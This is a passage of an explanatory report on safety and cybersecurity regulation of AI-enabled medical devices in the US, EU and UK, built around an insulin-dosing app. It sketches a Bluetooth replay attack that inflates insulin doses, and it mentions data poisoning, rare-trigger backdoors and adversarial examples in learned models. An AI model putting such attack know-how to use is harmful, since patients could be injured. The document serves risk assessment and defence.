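A programming defect has no measurable failure rate like that of a part that wears out. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, manufacturers therefore assume that the software will fail, setting the probability of failure to 1. They then classify the software by the worst harm that a failure could cause despite any safeguards outside the software:

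- **Class A:** no unacceptable risk.
- **Class B:** an injury that is not serious.
- **Class C:** serious injury or death.

The insulin app would probably be in class C, which requires the most detailed design records and testing. Assuming that the software will fail prevents manufacturers from relying on estimated failure probabilities like AECL's one in 100 billion for the Therac-25. They need not assume that every failure injures someone, since the patient may notice a wrong dose.

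This approach does not fit learned models well. A developer can measure a model's error rate on test patients, unlike the number of undiscovered bugs in software. But the measured rate may not hold for other patients, and it does not cover the ordinary code around the model. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published the guidance TIR34971 to help manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process but highlights hazards that a conventional analysis could overlook, such as unrepresentative training data, drift, and users who trust the output too much.

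### Security risk: exploitability

The security process uses exploitability in place of the probability of an attack. Exploitability is how easily someone could use a vulnerability, given the access, skill and effort required. AAMI's guidance TIR57 and its later standard SW96 describe this process and how it connects to the safety process. IEC 81001-5-1 covers the security work developers should do throughout a product's life, such as testing and handling newly discovered flaws.

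Engineers often rate exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They consider whether an attacker could reach the device over the internet or only from nearby, whether the attack needs a password or unusual conditions, and whether a user would have to do something first, such as open a file. A high exploitability score means an attack would be easy, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt one.

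The engineers then combine exploitability with the severity of the possible harm. The FDA calls the remaining risk controlled if it is acceptably low and uncontrolled if it is not. A flaw that is hard to exploit may still be an uncontrolled risk if it could kill a patient, and an easily exploited flaw may be a controlled risk if all it can do is dim the screen.

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA accepts either a worst-case rating or a lower one if the manufacturer justifies it and accounts for the device's whole life. It also recommends that manufacturers design out any vulnerability listed in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

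### One flaw in both processes

Suppose the insulin app stores a reading again whenever the sensor resends it, and bases its dose on the average of recent readings. As in the earlier example, the readings are 100, 100 and 250 mg/dL, the target is 100, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The table shows what happens if the patient's true glucose is 150.

| Copies of the 250 reading | Average | Recommended dose | Glucose after the dose |
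|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1.25 units | 100 |
| 2 | 175 | 1.9 units | 75 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.5 units | 50 |
| 10 | 225 | 3.1 units | 25 |

The safety team assumes that the app will store every copy it receives, so the estimate depends on how often copies arrive. The sensor resends a reading when it gets no confirmation, which in this example happens once in 1,000 transmissions. One extra copy leaves the patient at 75, which is not dangerous. The patient reaches 50 only after three lost confirmations in a row, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening if the losses are independent. With 10 million readings a year, this would happen about once a century. A weak signal could cause several losses in a row, so the true rate is probably higher, but the team might still wait until the next planned release to fix the flaw.

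The security team considers what an intruder would need. Someone within Bluetooth range could record one genuine message and resend it nine times without decrypting it or knowing anything about the model. If the equipment is cheap and the method well known, the flaw is easy to exploit, and a glucose level of 25 can kill. The team would classify the risk as uncontrolled and want to fix the flaw immediately.

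The two assessments lead to different decisions, so the teams have to share information. The FDA recommends that manufacturers check every known but unfixed bug for security effects, and the security team should learn of this one through that check. The security team also needs the safety team's judgment of how a patient would respond to 3.1 units. The FDA also wants manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

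The fix also has to go through both processes. A checksum, a number calculated from a message to reveal transmission errors, would not help because an exact copy of a message has a valid checksum. The FDA warns more generally that such checksums protect against electrical noise but not against a malicious person. It recommends single-use numbers for critical messages, and the signed, numbered readings described earlier would stop the repeats. But if the sensor's numbering restarted after a fault, the app might reject every new reading, so the safety team has to test for that before the fix is released.

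### US law and the FDA's guidance

In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made some security measures mandatory. Since March 29, 2023, manufacturers that apply to sell a "cyber device" in the United States have had to provide:

- a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, including regular patches and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities;
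- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including those from other companies.

A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. A scanner with a USB port for servicing counts even if its manufacturer never meant it to go online, so the law probably covers most new AI-enabled devices. The law's duties apply when a manufacturer makes a submission, so they may not apply to a device cleared in 2018 unless its manufacturer changes it in a way that requires a new one.

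A software bill of materials helps a manufacturer find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product. Chase and colleagues recommend that, for cloud-based devices, the bill of materials also cover cloud components such as virtual machines. However, a conventional list of software does not describe a model's training data, so it would not reveal that the data had been poisoned.

The FDA explains how to meet these requirements in its premarket cybersecurity guidance. The current edition, dated February 3, 2026, replaced one from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as making minor policy changes or technical clarifications. The revision aligned the guidance with new US quality management rules, which are based on the international standard ISO 13485 and took effect on February 2.

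FDA guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use other methods that satisfy the law. But the FDA can refuse clearance if a device's security is inadequate. Its example is alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not provide adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the product not substantially equivalent to its predicate.

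The FDA's guidance specifically for AI-enabled devices is still a draft, published in January 2025 and labeled "Not for implementation". According to an FDA bulletin, it covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device from design through maintenance. Mitra and colleagues note that the security threats it lists include data poisoning, model evasion, bias, and adversary-induced drift. The draft therefore covers attacks that can look like ordinary model failures.

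The FDA had earlier put the final guidance on the lower-priority B-list of its planned guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans a first draft of guidance on generative AI. These are goals, so the final guidance could still be late.

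### Updating a model within approved limits

Retraining can correct drift, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. If each review takes months, a manufacturer might keep an outdated model on the market to avoid repeated applications.

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, can make them without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a final edition on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

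A plan has three main parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for the insulin app might allow yearly retraining on new data from adults with the same type of sensor. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it performed at least as well as the old one in every age group and if fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its recommended doses were dangerously large. Offering the app to children would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

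Testing against such a limit takes a lot of data. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous dose in 300,000 independent tests would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

The manufacturer would therefore need about 300,000 tests without a dangerous dose to be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. The test cases would also have to resemble the patients who will use the new version.

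The FDA generally considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, and it recommends less security documentation for such changes. It says it will still consider known security concerns, whatever the type of change. Less documentation is sensible for a corrected formula, but retraining also brings in new data, which someone may have poisoned. Because even a thorough test could miss a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates, manufacturers should check where the data came from even if the program's structure has not changed.

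### Patching fast or testing first

Delaying a patch leaves devices exposed to attack, but rushing it can introduce a new fault. Section 524B reflects both concerns. Manufacturers must release routine patches on a regular cycle that they can justify, but they must release patches "as soon as possible" for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

The FDA usually does not require a new 510(k) submission for a change that only strengthens security. The manufacturer still has to test the patched device and document the results, and this is often what takes time.

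How much testing a patch needs depends on what it changes. Suppose the insulin app uses a math library with a security flaw, and the corrected version rounds some numbers differently. The manufacturer can run 300,000 stored cases through the old and new versions of the app and compare the doses. At a tenth of a second per case, this takes a little over eight hours. If all the doses match, the patch probably has not changed the model's behavior.

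The same comparison is much less useful after retraining, because the new model is supposed to give different doses. The manufacturer then needs evidence that the new doses are better, which may require new data from patients. A change control plan can reduce the delay for planned retraining, but it helps less with a vulnerability that nobody anticipated.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use encourages manufacturers to act quickly on uncontrolled risks by exempting them from some reporting requirements. To qualify, they must know of no resulting deaths or serious injuries, tell customers within 30 days, fix the problem within 60 days, and belong to an organization that shares information about threats. While the manufacturer tests a patch, users can rely on a temporary safeguard. For example, insulin app users could turn off automatic transfer of readings and type them in, although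 this makes mistakes more likely.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers track the share of vulnerabilities they fix, how long each patch takes to develop, and how long it takes to reach every device. A manufacturer that tracks only development time may overlook thousands of devices still running unpatched software.

Manufacturers have no formula for deciding how long to test a patch. A manufacturer can estimate the chance that a patch contains a serious fault, as Abbott could for its pacemakers, but not the chance of an attack during another week of testing. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw the patch fixes is a strong reason to release it sooner. If hospitals can disconnect the device without endangering patients, the manufacturer can test for longer.

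### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, AI-enabled medical devices fall under the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, which includes managing risks and information security, and must specify the security measures needed to run it, such as protection against unauthorized access. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an organization that a government has designated to check products.

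The AI Act adds further requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices that need such an assessment. Article 15 covers accidents and attacks together:

- **Accuracy:** the system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is.
- **Robustness:** it must cope as well as possible with errors and faults. If it keeps learning, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs.
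- **Cybersecurity:** it must resist attempts to alter its behavior, including, where appropriate, data poisoning and adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act so that its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

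One reason for the delay is a lack of standards. Developers who follow the EU's official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore know in general terms what Article 15 requires, but not which tests will be enough.

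Lawmakers also disagree about how far the AI Act should apply to medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the May 2026 agreement behind the amendment. The agreement exempted machinery from direct application of the act but gave medical devices a narrower concession, which lets the European Commission limit the act's requirements where device law already has similar ones.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the act's first annex, according to text quoted by CPME (2026), which represents European doctors. Most of the act's requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly to Section B products. The EU would instead have to write similar requirements into device law. The proposal was still before the Parliament and Council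 in July 2026. If they adopt this part before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to medical devices.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI-enabled devices under general medical device law and is developing further guidance on software and AI. It also runs the AI Airlock, a program in which manufacturers and regulators work through the problems of particular AI products. EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland, so the European reform matters there. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that the Commission's proposal followed an evaluation of existing device law that began in 2024.

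### What public summaries reveal about security assessments

Mitra and colleagues found either no security assessment method or an inadequate one in over 65% of AI-enabled device summaries. Whether a method is adequate is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers favor analyzing the whole connected system and have developed tools for doing so. Another security expert might accept some of the methods they rejected.

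Summaries also leave out much of what manufacturers submit. Lin and colleagues found no safety assessment results in the summaries of 496 of 691 devices (71.8%) and no mention of adherence to international safety standards for 347 (50.2%). One of the 496 had gone through premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety, so its manufacturer almost certainly gave the FDA results that the summary omits. The security reports that the FDA now recommends are also part of the submission, and publishing them in full could help attackers.

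Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Lin and colleagues found safety assessment results for 36.8% of devices cleared before 2021 but only 13.4% of later ones, while Mitra and colleagues found that recent summaries mentioned security assessments more often. Manufacturers may have become more careful about security and less careful about safety, or they may just have changed what they put in the summaries.

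Most of the devices are also too old to show the effect of section 524B. The 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied were on the market by July 2023, four months after the law took effect, and they amount to roughly two-thirds of the 1,016 devices that Mitra and colleagues counted at the end of 2024. To find out whether manufacturers now assess security properly, researchers would need access to the confidential submissions, or the FDA would have to publish totals from them.

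### Do the rules lag behind the technology?

Babic and colleagues argue that US oversight of devices already on sale grew out of rules for hardware such as stents and hip implants, so it is poorly suited to problems such as drift. They consider either improving the current reporting system or replacing it with a different kind of regulation. They also think reports of ordinary malfunctions may burden manufacturers without revealing much about the AI.

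The FDA's position is in effect that its general rules already cover these products. Its security objectives explicitly apply to devices with AI and cloud services, and manufacturers can choose their own methods as long as they meet the legal requirements. This flexibility lets the rules apply to new technology without new legislation. Change control plans also directly address a problem that hardware rules were not written to handle. The FDA's position is less convincing for problems specific to learned models, because the guidance that addresses them most directly has been in draft for almost two years.

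According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the industry has long described Europe's device rules as difficult to work with and has broadly welcomed the European Commission's proposal to change them. The proposal would put some software in lower risk classes, reduce surveillance audits to one every two years, and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. The industry's complaint has some merit, because duplicate paperwork does not protect patients. But a longer reporting deadline could delay the discovery of a fault or an attack that affects many hospitals.

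Others oppose parts of the reform. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organizations, warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing requirements. CPME wants more guidance for the industry but no change to the current frameworks, because it values stable legislation.

The manufacturers that Chase and colleagues interviewed said they adopt AI only after careful risk analysis, and are especially careful where it would directly affect treatment. Such caution may prevent some injuries, but companies have to decide for themselves what counts as careful. Chase and colleagues found no universally adopted framework for developing AI systems, and the commonly used ones include little guidance on retiring a model. A hospital could therefore keep using an AI-enabled device after its manufacturer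 has stopped checking the model for drift or releasing security patches.
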